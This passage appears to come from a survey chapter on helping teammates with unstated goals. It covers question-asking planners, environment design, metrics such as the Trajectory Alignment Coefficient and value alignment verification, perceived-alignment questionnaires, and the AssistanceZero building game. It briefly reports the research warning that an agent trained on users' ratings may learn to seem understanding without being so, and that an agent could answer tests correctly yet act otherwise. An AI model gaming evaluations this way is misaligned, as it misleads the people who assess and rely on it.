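2. If it can bring about everything in the end state that the person expects, by whatever means, it does so without asking anything. The true goal must be somewhere in that state.
3. Otherwise it ranks the unstated facts by how much an answer is likely to settle, and asks about the top one.
4. After a yes, it adds the fact to the goal, and stops if the goal has become impossible. After a no, it drops the fact, and acts if it can now achieve everything that remains. If neither happens, it asks about the next fact.

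The ranking depends partly on how well each fact would explain the person's plan. If $C(\pi^H)$ is the length of that plan and $C(\hat{\pi}^*_f)$ is the length of the shortest plan, in the person's task model, that achieves the stated goal and fact $f$, then

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat{\pi}^*_f)|}$$

The ladder plan has five steps, but a person who only wanted tea would need just two, to take the nearest leaves and make the tea. Getting good leaves takes all five, so the fact that the leaves are good scores 1 (with $\beta = 1$, as in the tests). The presence of water scores only 0.05 because it doesn't explain the extra steps. This low score is awkward because people leave out things like water, but it can only delay the question, so the robot still ends up with the right goal.

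A robot that skips the questions and reproduces the whole expected state might also do unnecessary work, such as carrying the ladder to the cupboard and leaving it there.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems from five domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They deleted one fact from each goal and gave a simulated person a task model that lacked some of the robot's real constraints. The robot needed no questions in 13 problems. In the other 12, it asked about roughly 63% of the facts it could have asked about, on average. The share was 90% in the block problems, which had few facts, and one problem about planetary rovers took 29 questions on average. The reduction in questions came mostly from cases in which the robot could satisfy every expectation at once.

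### When no reward function fits both task models

Assistance games assume that human and agent share one reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no such function if the human and agent model the task differently. In their example, one switch takes an agent to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the agent press the wrong switch.

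The example works only if the reward attaches to the switches. A supervisor who could reward the safe end state directly would get the right result in both task models. But Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people write rewards that reflect both the outcome they want and the solution they expect, so the problem is probably real.

The agent therefore looks for the expectations behind the reward. It finds every state that all the best plans in the person's task model visit, which the person may want it to visit, and every state that none of these plans visits, which the person may want it to avoid. It then looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible expectations, and asks the person about the ones that prevent this. In grid worlds of up to 144 squares, this took between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A modified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that can't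 ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method violated none, but this follows from assuming that the agent knows the person's task model exactly and that every answer is correct.

### Bottlenecks and implicit subgoals

Tulli and colleagues don't require the agent to know the person's task model exactly. They look for bottleneck states, which lie on every path from the start to the goal. Crossing the river and passing through the centre are both bottlenecks in the tourist's task model, but neither is one in the agent's, because the metro avoids both. Implicit subgoals are the bottlenecks in the person's task model that the person also wants to visit. For the tourist, that means the centre but not necessarily the river. The agent needs a plan in which every path that reaches the museum also passes through all the implicit subgoals.

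This definition covers only what people believe to be unavoidable. A tourist who knows about the metro may still not ask to walk, assuming that any sensible guide would do so. That wish is also unstated, but it is not a bottleneck because the tourist knows they could take the metro instead.

The agent starts with a set of task models that the person might have. To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of them, it assigns a penalty to visiting the state and a smaller reward to reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some path to the goal avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The number of models to check is finite even if the original set is infinite, because bottlenecks depend on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are to succeed.

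The agent then pools the bottleneck states from all the models and searches for the largest combinations it can achieve together, starting with the full set. If one plan achieves every state, the agent can follow it. Otherwise, the agent tries leaving out one state at a time until a plan achieves the rest, and it has to find out which states the person can do without.

### Which question to ask first

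Each question has a cost, and the agent stops asking when it can either guarantee a satisfactory plan or rule one out. Let $B$ be the candidate subgoals it hasn't asked about, $K$ the ones the person has confirmed and $I$ the true set. The expected cost of asking about state $s$ next is

$$Q(B, K, s) = C(s) + P(s \in I)\,V(B \setminus \{s\}, K \cup \{s\}) + P(s \notin I)\,V(B \setminus \{s\}, K)$$

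where $C(s)$ is the cost of the question itself and $V$ is the expected cost of the best questions after it. $V$ is zero if the agent can't achieve $K$, or if it can achieve $K$ and $B$ together. The agent picks the question with the lowest $Q$.

Suppose that, because of the roadworks, the agent can take the tourist through the city centre or over an old bridge, but not both. It estimates a probability of 0.5 that the tourist wants the centre and 0.2 that they want the bridge. If it asks about the bridge first, the tourist says no with probability 0.8, and the agent can stop asking because a route through the centre covers everything the tourist might still want. Otherwise it also has to ask about the centre, so it asks 1.2 questions on average. Asking about the centre first takes 1.5 questions on average, because half the time the tourist says yes and the agent has to ask about the bridge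 too.

Here the agent should ask about the less likely subgoal first, because a "no" means it doesn't need to ask anything else. If the agent can reach neither place, it should ask about the more likely subgoal first, because a single "yes" then shows that no plan will work. Starting with the centre then takes 1.5 questions on average, and starting with the bridge takes 1.8.

In the 2025 version of the work, the planner treats yes and no as equally likely, so it would expect 1.5 questions in either order in all these cases. Tulli and colleagues also give a proof sketch that the agent should always begin with the candidates it can't reach. In principle this can make the planning problem much smaller, though the speed-up they measured was 5% at most. This order can also be wrong when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose the tourist wants the centre and the bridge with a probability of 0.9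 each, and a ferry trip that no longer runs with a probability of 0.1, all independently. Asking about the ferry first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the centre and then the bridge takes 2.09, because the tourist will usually say yes to both, which shows that no route will satisfy them.

The 2026 conference version by Tulli and colleagues compares this strategy with asking about every bottleneck, in four kinds of grid world. Each cell gives the average number of questions with the strategy, then without it:

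| Grid world | 4 × 4 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four rooms joined by doors | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddles to avoid | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Good and bad rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

The strategy saved the most where there were many bottlenecks. It saved nothing in the largest four-room world, where the simulated people had fewer than two bottlenecks on average. These averages are rough because each setting had only three runs. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Narrowing down the candidates took over five minutes on a 64-core server for a world of only 8 × 8 squares.

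### Does the agent know what people believe?

The savings from Tulli and colleagues' method depend on a short list of plausible beliefs, and their experiments used between 5 and 20 task models. The set could contain every possible model, which is why they call their assumption about it weak, but the method would then be almost useless. For nearly any state, we can imagine a city where every route passes through it, so nearly every state would become a candidate.

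An agent could shorten the list by observing people. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer from someone's behaviour how they believe the world responds to their actions. But when an agent estimates both beliefs and goals from the same behaviour, many combinations again fit equally well. People's beliefs also change as they see what the agent does, so a list that was right for the first task may be out of date by the third.

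Another approach is to look for gaps in what the person has shown the agent. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances, which could mean that they don't care about the laptop or that they were too busy with the cup. The robot compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies in simulations where a controller did or didn't optimise it. It then picks out the features the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after the robot pointed out these features than after getting no guidance or just watching the robot.

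This method doesn't require a model of the person's beliefs, although the robot does need a list of features that might matter. But the method looks for variation, and things that people consider inevitable don't vary across their demonstrations. If the tourist demonstrated ten routes, all ten would pass through the centre, so the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

Language models might supply the missing list, and Tulli and colleagues suggest using them as proxies for users' beliefs. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) checks such guesses by having a model predict a user's expectations from the first request alone, then measuring how many of the expectations in the user's later feedback the model had predicted.

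### Can people answer the questions?

All these algorithms assume that the person recognises a subgoal when asked about it and always answers correctly. Tulli and colleagues partly tested this with 54 people recruited online. Each participant imagined one of two situations. In one, they wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, believing they would have to take a ferry. In the other, they asked for coffee and expected dark roast, believing the robot couldn't reach the light roast. Participants then compared a robot that asked one targeted question with one that asked about everything, using 22 questions in the museum situation and five in the coffee situation.

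About 69% said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question. This shows that people dislike being asked many questions, but not that the algorithm chose a good one, because no robot in the study asked just one question, chosen at random.

The answers are more troubling for the theory. Only 68% matched the best way of carrying out the task, and nearly everyone got the question about loading the coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take the errors as a sign that people's task models differed from the robot's. Some "errors" may also have been accurate reports of what the participant wanted, since the study scored answers against the robot's best plan. But if people did misreport their wishes this often, the algorithm could easily reach wrong conclusions. In the bridge example, the tourist wants the bridge with a probability of 0.2. If answers are right 68% of the time, a yes raises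 this only to 0.35, so the tourist probably doesn't want the bridge, yet the algorithm would treat the yes as certain.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models both task models and the person's plan, and had another language model play the person. None of the models asked a question unless prompted to. When they did ask, Gemma's rate of identifying exactly the hidden goals rose from 18% to 55% in block-stacking problems, but Qwen's fell from 56% to 52% in rover problems. The model playing the person knew the true goals but sometimes gave false answers, for example that the robot's list of goals was already complete.

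Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*. They argue from research on human-computer interaction that people often approach an AI system before they have a definite goal, and form one as they go. Someone who asks for advice on productivity may not have realised that they are burnt out. If the agent asks such a person what they want, there may be no correct answer yet, and the question can influence the answer they arrive at. A tourist who has never thought about the bridge might say yes just because the agent brought it up.

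This objection is stronger for essays and life advice than for tea. People can tell whether they would mind tea without water even if they have never thought about it. Some evidence also suggests that preferences are fairly stable once people discover them. In a user study for *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a system that helps people work out what they want during creative tasks, only 4 of 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of an earlier preference. The conversations were short, though, so this is weak evidence about teammates who work together for months.

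### Changing the environment instead

The people who set up a team can sometimes change the environment so that no one needs to ask about an unstated requirement. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a greenhouse robot to water the plants, expecting it to use a watering pail and not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot sprays water over the hot heat lamps, which shatter and set the plants on fire. Moving the hose out of reach or covering the lamps beforehand would have prevented this.

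The method counts the facts that differ between the end state the person expects and the one the robot produces. Because the person's exact plan is usually unknown, the method calculates the smallest and largest possible number of differences, then looks for the cheapest changes to the environment that bring both below a chosen limit. No one has to answer questions, but the designer still needs to know the person's model of the task and be able to change the surroundings. Such changes are realistic in a greenhouse but not in a city, where they could mean closing the metro so that a tourist sees the centre.

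## Measuring alignment: reward comparisons, behavioural tests and questionnaires

An agent may infer the wrong goal for its teammate, so researchers need ways to check. They can compare the agent's reward function with the person's, test what the agent does or would choose, or ask people how well the agent seems to match what they want. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Comparing weights and comparing choices

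An obvious way to check the search team's agent is to compare its estimate of $w$ with the soldier's own, but an agent with a closer estimate can give worse advice. Suppose the soldier's $w$ is 0.7 and every house in town has a threat of either 30% or 70%. By their own priorities, the soldier should wait for the armoured robot at the 70% houses and enter the others without waiting. An agent with $w = 0.60$ is off by 0.10 but gives the right advice at every house. An agent with $w = 0.78$ is off by only 0.08 but wrongly recommends waiting at the 30% houses, because its weight is above the 0.77 threshold for waiting there.

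Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish two ways to compare reward functions. Feature-space metrics compare the features and their relative weights, while policy-space metrics compare the resulting behaviour. Sanneman and Shah designed both to measure how well a person understands a robot's reward function, since a person who knows what the robot has learned incorrectly can teach it more efficiently. The same calculations can also measure how closely the reward function a robot has learned matches the person's own.

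For the feature-space score, list the features each party considers and how each party ranks them in pairs. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists, the score is the share of all the entries that appear in both:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Both agents above would score a perfect 1, because they consider health and time and put health first, as the soldier does. An agent with $w = 0.45$ would score 0.5, since it has the right two features in the wrong order. A high score therefore shows that the agent considers the right features in the right order, but not that it weights them correctly.

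One policy-space metric is the share of choices between trajectories on which both parties would agree. (A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a task to the end.) Another metric divides the reward a demonstration earns by the best possible reward. This ratio is only meaningful when rewards are positive. In the search task every outcome has a negative reward, so a demonstration that loses twice as much as the best one would score 2, even though the best one would score 1.

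A high policy-space score applies only to the situations in the test. The agent with $w = 0.60$ gets a perfect score in this town, but at a house with a 50% threat it would send the soldier in when the soldier should wait. Sanneman and Shah also propose adding all the metrics into one composite number, which would hide this kind of discrepancy. They planned an experiment to find out which explanations of a reward function people understand best, but the paper has no results from it.

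### Kendall's rank correlation

Policy comparisons often come down to comparing two rankings, and the standard tool for that is Kendall's rank correlation. Suppose the soldier ranks four goals in this order: stay unhurt, protect the residents, finish quickly, save the robot's battery. The agent has the same ranking except that it puts finishing quickly above protecting the residents. Four goals make six pairs. The rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one, so the correlation is

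$$\frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. A score of 0.67 means that the two rankings agree on 83% of the pairs, not two-thirds of them.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a measure of reward functions, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or compares them in pairs. The reward function also ranks them, by the total reward each one earns. The coefficient is then

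$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person ties. If the agent in the example were indifferent between the residents and speed, it would score $5/\sqrt{6 \cdot 5} \approx 0.91$, so indifference costs less than a reversal. A reward function that scores every outcome zero ties every pair, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

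Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of the four options differ only on this pair, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

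The score does not show how much a disagreement matters. If the reward function instead ranked staying parked above a safe trip and matched the person on everything else, it would also score 0.67. But a car with that reward function would never go anywhere, whereas the original one would drive safely whenever a safe trip was possible.

The coefficient needs only a person's comparisons, whereas earlier distance measures needed a correct reward function to compare with, which is usually unavailable. It also ignores differences that don't affect behaviour, so doubling all the rewards leaves the score unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, a common training aid that adds bonuses for progress and later subtracts them. The bonuses change each trajectory's total by an amount that depends only on where it started, so they can't reorder trajectories with the same starting conditions.

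If the trajectories all come from one kind of situation, the score won't reveal disagreements elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with visibly different behaviour, which they got from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their small test environment, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

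Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 people who had experience with reinforcement learning. The task involved an agent on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions.

Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a chart also showed where the rankings differed. The average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the measured time excludes the time an expert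 would need to rank the trajectories.

However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that people can use the coefficient when the preferences behind it are perfectly accurate. It doesn't show what happens when a real expert is inconsistent or ranks trajectories by something other than what they care about. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead in those cases.

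*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used a person's judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the total reward that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second. This difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants (the standard errors were 20 and 18 percentage points). The second group also reported a 30% lower workload.

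Participants who had the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers developed a smooth version that a learning algorithm can maximise directly. When the algorithm used the same 148 comparisons, agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the environment's standard reward function. A reward function fitted to an expert's comparisons can therefore still fall well short of the expert's goal. If an algorithm has chosen the weights to agree with a set of comparisons, that agreement is no longer independent evidence of alignment, and a fair check needs new comparisons.

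### A driver's test for agents

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how a person could check an agent's alignment with as few questions as possible. They compare the check to a driver's test. The examiner only needs to find out whether the candidate is good enough, not exactly what the candidate wants, and the same test should work for every candidate.

They count an agent as aligned if, wherever it starts, it does nearly as well by the human's reward function $R$ as anyone could:

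$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest average reward that any behaviour could obtain from state $s$, $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is the average reward that the agent's behaviour $\pi'$ would obtain from that state, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall. Alignment is exact when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

A tester might try to check whether the agent's reward function belongs to the consistent reward set, which contains all the reward functions that make the human's best behaviour optimal. But that set always includes the all-zero reward function, and an agent with no preferences might do anything. The test therefore needs a smaller set, the aligned reward set, which contains only reward functions $R'$ for which every optimal behaviour is also optimal for the human:

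$$\text{OPT}(R') \subseteq \text{OPT}(R)$$

For the soldier with $w = 0.7$ in the town with 30% and 70% houses, the consistent set runs from 0.59 to 0.77, including the end points. The aligned set excludes them because an agent exactly at a threshold is indifferent and could give the wrong advice.

Such a test can be very short because most questions are redundant. Suppose the town has houses at every threat level from 5% to 95% in steps of 5, and the soldier should wait when the threat is above 43%. Two questions are enough to test an agent that follows a reward function of this form. If the agent strictly prefers waiting at 45% and walking in at 40%, its $w$ must be between 0.69 and 0.71, so it also gives the right advice at the other 17 levels.

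The general method does the same with more features. For every state, and every pair of a best action $a$ and a worse action $b$, the agent's weights $w'$ must satisfy

$$w' \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

where $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ are the average totals of each feature, with later amounts discounted, if the agent takes that action and then behaves as the human would want. Each inequality cuts away some of the possible weights. A standard optimisation technique, linear programming, then identifies the inequalities that the others already imply, and the test leaves them out.

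How many questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can answer. With $k$ features and at most $d$ possible next states after any action, Brown and colleagues give these figures:

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact verification |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 |
| The reward of individual states | At most $k$ |
| The long-run value of states and actions | At most $k(d + 1)$ |
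| Preferences between trajectories | A logarithmic number, if the trajectories are random |
| The action the agent would take | No number is enough |

Carefully chosen preference questions can do even better. Two were enough to test alignment in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. One checks that the agent would rather finish than wander on land, and the other that it would rather cross land than water.

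Questions about actions can't give certainty because an agent that chooses correctly once might choose differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking states to ask about. One, picking states where a mistake would be serious, produced long tests with many redundant questions. Another, a method from machine teaching that looks for the most informative example trajectories, used fewer questions and was nearly always right.

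### When nobody can write the values down

These tests assume that the human knows their reward function. Most people can only say which of two outcomes they prefer, and the same is true of many agents. For this case, Brown and colleagues collect a person's preferences between trajectories and estimate a reward function from them. They drop comparisons in which the estimated rewards differ by less than $\varepsilon$, along with any that are redundant. The remaining comparisons become the test, and an agent passes if it answers them all as the person did.

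In a driving simulator, with preferences from a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 preferences collected. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%. The method's value for its intended users is still largely unknown, and Brown and colleagues call for a full user study.

The tests also depend on the agent being rational, meaning that the same reward function determines both its answers and its actions. Otherwise, an agent could answer every comparison correctly and then act on something else. The tests also depend on the human and the agent sharing a list of features. If the soldier cares about frightened residents as well as health and time, but the test covers only health and time, an agent that ignores the residents can pass. Brown and colleagues suggest that even an approximate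 test has some value, and that robots could ask for new input when their features can't explain what a person does.

They also prove that, in principle, two test environments are enough to verify an agent across infinitely many others with the same states and reward function. But this is not a practical procedure, because the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it.

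The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is partly a response to this work. Muslimani and colleagues object that a pass or fail based on optimal behaviour ignores how an agent ranks everything short of the optimum. That ranking matters if the agent is still learning on the job, because its mistakes affect its teammates. Muslimani and colleagues also list the driver's test among the methods that require a known reward function, although the version for implicit values works from preferences, as the coefficient does. The driver's test suits a team deciding whether to deploy an agent, which needs a threshold, while the coefficient suits a designer adjusting weights, who needs to know whether the last change helped.

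### Asking people whether an agent shares their values

Users can't see an agent's reward function and few will formally test the agent, so they judge it by what they have seen it do. Perceived value alignment is how far a person believes an agent's behaviour matches their values, goals and preferences. Hegemann and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, because earlier user studies had relied on unvalidated questions.

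They started with 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and had seven experts rate the remaining 274 for relevance. This left 106. A sample of 607 people then rated these statements after seeing one of six scenarios, such as a self-driving car, a photo editor or a care robot that enforces health goals against a patient's will. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and settled on two groups:

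- **Value understanding** (eight statements) is about whether the agent seems to grasp what matters to the user. One statement is that it "knows why I prefer a certain action".
- **Value manifestation** (five statements) is about whether its actions and results reflect what matters to the user. One statement is that it "led me away from what I wanted", so agreement lowers the score.

People rate each statement on a five-point scale, and the overall score is the average of the mean scores for the two groups of statements, understanding and manifestation. After the researchers had dropped two of the original 15 statements, this two-group structure held in a separate sample of 259 people. Answers within each group were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation). There is also a six-statement version.

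To test the scale's validity, Hegemann and colleagues showed people matched scenarios. In one pair, a self-driving car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or made a risky turn. In the other, a travel assistant either planned a budget trip to London in England, or mistook the destination for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Across 658 people, the better agent scored higher on manifestation, by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the assistant. The differences in understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45. People also gave higher scores the more they trusted the system and lower scores the creepier they found it. Scores were only weakly related to how much people liked technology in general.

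This is good evidence that the scale distinguishes agents that serve their users from agents that don't. It is less clear whether the scale measures only values. An assistant that confuses two cities has made a factual mistake, but it might share the user's priorities completely. Manifestation also overlaps with ratings of a system's reliability and competence (a correlation of 0.67). The statements may have split into two groups partly because of their wording, since all the understanding statements are positive and all the manifestation statements are negative. The groups don't match the researchers' original distinction between values, goals and preferences.

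The validation studies used videos and text rather than real interaction, and all the participants came from the United States or Britain. There are no norms yet, so a score of 3.8 means little unless it is compared with the score of another agent or an earlier version of the same one.

### Good teammates and aligned teammates

Two other questionnaires measure whether an agent is good to work with. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) developed them with 409 participants, who played a card game, checked facts with a chatbot or had used a route planner for electric cars.

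The 14-item Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a single piece of joint work. People rate, for example, whether the agent made its intentions clear, was predictable and responded to guidance. The nine-item Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team, which may take repeated work together to develop. It covers the team as a whole, the agent's contribution and the person's own. Attig and colleagues didn't give the teaming scale to users of the route planner because they doubted that people could see such a system as a partner with goals.

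Neither scale directly measures whether the agent prefers the same outcome as the person. An agent that announces every plan to the soldier, behaves predictably and accepts corrections at once could score well on cooperativity even if it always starts by favouring speed and the soldier has to keep correcting its priorities. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale should detect this problem because people rate whether the agent prefers a different outcome.

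Attig and colleagues tested the scales with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on limited hints from their partners. Each of 94 students played with a person, with an agent that followed rules based on human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. On the six-point scale, average cooperativity ratings were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. The low rating for the learned agent fits the expectation that people would find its style hard to read. The small gap between the person and the rule-based agent is harder to interpret because, just before giving their ratings, participants found out who or what their partner had been.

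The cooperativity scale was very consistent in all three studies, but the teaming scale was less so. Consistency for its statements about one's own contribution ranged from 0.37 to 0.78, and the usual minimum is 0.7, so researchers should be careful about reporting that part separately.

### Tacit understanding

Teammates sometimes need to judge a situation alike without discussing it. Li, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *TUX*, instead of asking people about it. Their task comes from the party game Wavelength. A person places a cue, such as "a large party", on a line between two extremes, here "leave early and rest" and "meet people". An AI agent does the same, and neither sees the other's answer.

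A person and an agent each place the same cues on a line of length 1, and the Tacit Understanding Index is one minus the average distance between their placements. If the person places a cue at 0.8 and the agent places it at 0.6, they score 0.8 for that cue. The main analysis used six cues, 241 people and 200 agents. Each agent was a language model with an invented life history and personality.

Li and colleagues paired each person with the agent most similar in personality and thinking style. These pairs scored 0.667 on average, compared with 0.651 across all agents, a small but statistically reliable difference. Differences in personality and decision-making style, together with the person's confidence, explained about 19% of the variation in scores. Confidence was the strongest predictor. More confident people scored lower, which Li and colleagues link to their more extreme placements.

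For comparison, two players who placed every cue at random would be a third of the line apart on average and score 0.667, the same as the matched pairs. This comparison is only rough, because people don't place cues at random. An agent that always chose the middle would score at least 0.5 on every cue and average 0.75 against random placements. A high score can therefore come from cautious answers, and the index is more informative about differences between pairs than about how well the players in any one pair understand each other.

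The instructions also differed, as people had to guess where a like-minded person would place the cue, while agents answered from their own perspective. The index therefore measures whether a person and an agent happen to judge alike, which could make teamwork easier, but not whether the agent can work out the views of someone who judges differently, which is the harder problem when a teammate leaves goals unstated.

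### When the measures disagree

The soldier in the earlier example has a $w$ of 0.7 but treats a 70% threat as 30%, and so wants to walk in when they should wait. Agent A infers the correct weight, 0.7, and recommends waiting. Agent B takes the soldier's choices at face value, infers a weight of 0.5, and recommends walking in.

| At houses with a 70% threat | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the weight | 0 | 0.2 |
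| Agrees with the soldier's own choice | Never | Always |
| Average loss if the soldier follows the advice, by the soldier's weights | 3.0 | 4.9 |

A comparison of weights favours agent A. In a driver's test, agent A passes and agent B fails if the tester works out the right answers from the soldier's weight and the true threat levels. The results are reversed if the tester uses the soldier's own choices as the answer key.

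Before the mission, the soldier would probably rate agent B as better aligned, since agent A keeps recommending something they don't want to do. They might change their mind after following agent B into several houses with gunmen. They might also turn against agent A after waiting for the robot at houses that turned out to be empty, as 30% of these houses would, even though the advice to wait was right. The soldier's ranking of the two agents could therefore depend on when the ratings are taken.

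Team performance doesn't show whether people and agents are aligned either. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a Hanabi experiment with 241 people, in which the team's final score was not the best predictor of which AI teammates people preferred. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. People evidently noticed something about their partners that the score didn't measure, but not necessarily whether the partners shared their priorities.

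The disagreement becomes more serious if developers train agents on one of these measures. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that their scale could serve as a training signal, with ratings from either users or a language model answering for them. They warn that an agent trained this way may learn to appear to understand without understanding anything, and recommend adding behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression. In the soldier example, such a measure would have to count injuries and delays, because measuring agreement with the soldier's choices would again reward agent B's mistake.

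## Simulation studies: agents that help without being told the goal

An agent's guess about a teammate's goal is hard to check when nobody has stated the goal. In a simulation, an experimenter can give a soldier a $w$ of 0.7, hide the number from the agent, and later compare it with the agent's estimate. The agent can also practise on thousands of missions.

The drawback is that the simulated person behaves as the designer assumed. If the soldier chooses by the Boltzmann formula and the agent's human model is the same formula, the agent's only mistakes will come from having too little data. A real soldier who misreads warnings or gets irritated would cause other mistakes that don't appear in the simulation.

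### A building game with a hidden blueprint

In the assistance game of *AssistanceZero*, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that each hold air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. The assistant sees the grid and what the human does, and the two can't talk.

Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the building and loses one for each wrong change. With about $10^{400}$ possible houses, the assistant can't list every goal and apply Bayes' rule to each. But real houses have structure, so an assistant that sees someone outline a foundation can start digging it out while knowing little else about the plan. It needs more specific information to place the final decorations.

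The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the most carefully tuned version built only 7% of the house.

The method that worked, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks are correct, so a neural network predicts both from everything that has happened so far. The assistant then plans as follows:

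1. It picks a promising action of its own to try out in simulation.
2. It draws a likely human response from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the kinds of block that might belong at each position.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet considered, and the network estimates how much reward would follow from there.
5. After many such simulations, it favours the actions that it explored most often.

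If the network gives a probability $p$ that a block belongs somewhere, placing it there earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, ignoring any later effects. The assistant therefore gains 0.6 points from a block it is 80% sure of and loses points by placing one it is less than 50% sure of. *MindZero* (2026), which poses a similar task with coloured blocks, describes the difficulty of deciding when to act, since a helper that waits for certainty has little left to help with and one that commits too early may have to undo its work.

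With a simulated human that imitated recorded players, the assistant built 27% of the house. The human made 158 changes to the building instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. Searching ahead mattered only during training, since the assistant later did just as well by acting on the network's first suggestion. A version without memory contributed nothing, presumably because much of the evidence about the goal comes from the human's earlier actions.

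### Which simulated human to learn from

The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. An experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions. They then compared eight simulated humans. Two had learned by trial and error to build efficiently, and one of these approximates the Boltzmann formula. Three imitated the recordings. The other three combined imitation with planning, searching for actions that advanced the house but favouring those a recorded player would probably have taken. The table shows four of the eight. The middle column shows each model's error in predicting real players who were building alone, so lower is better.

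| Builder | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (Boltzmann-like) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Trial and error (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

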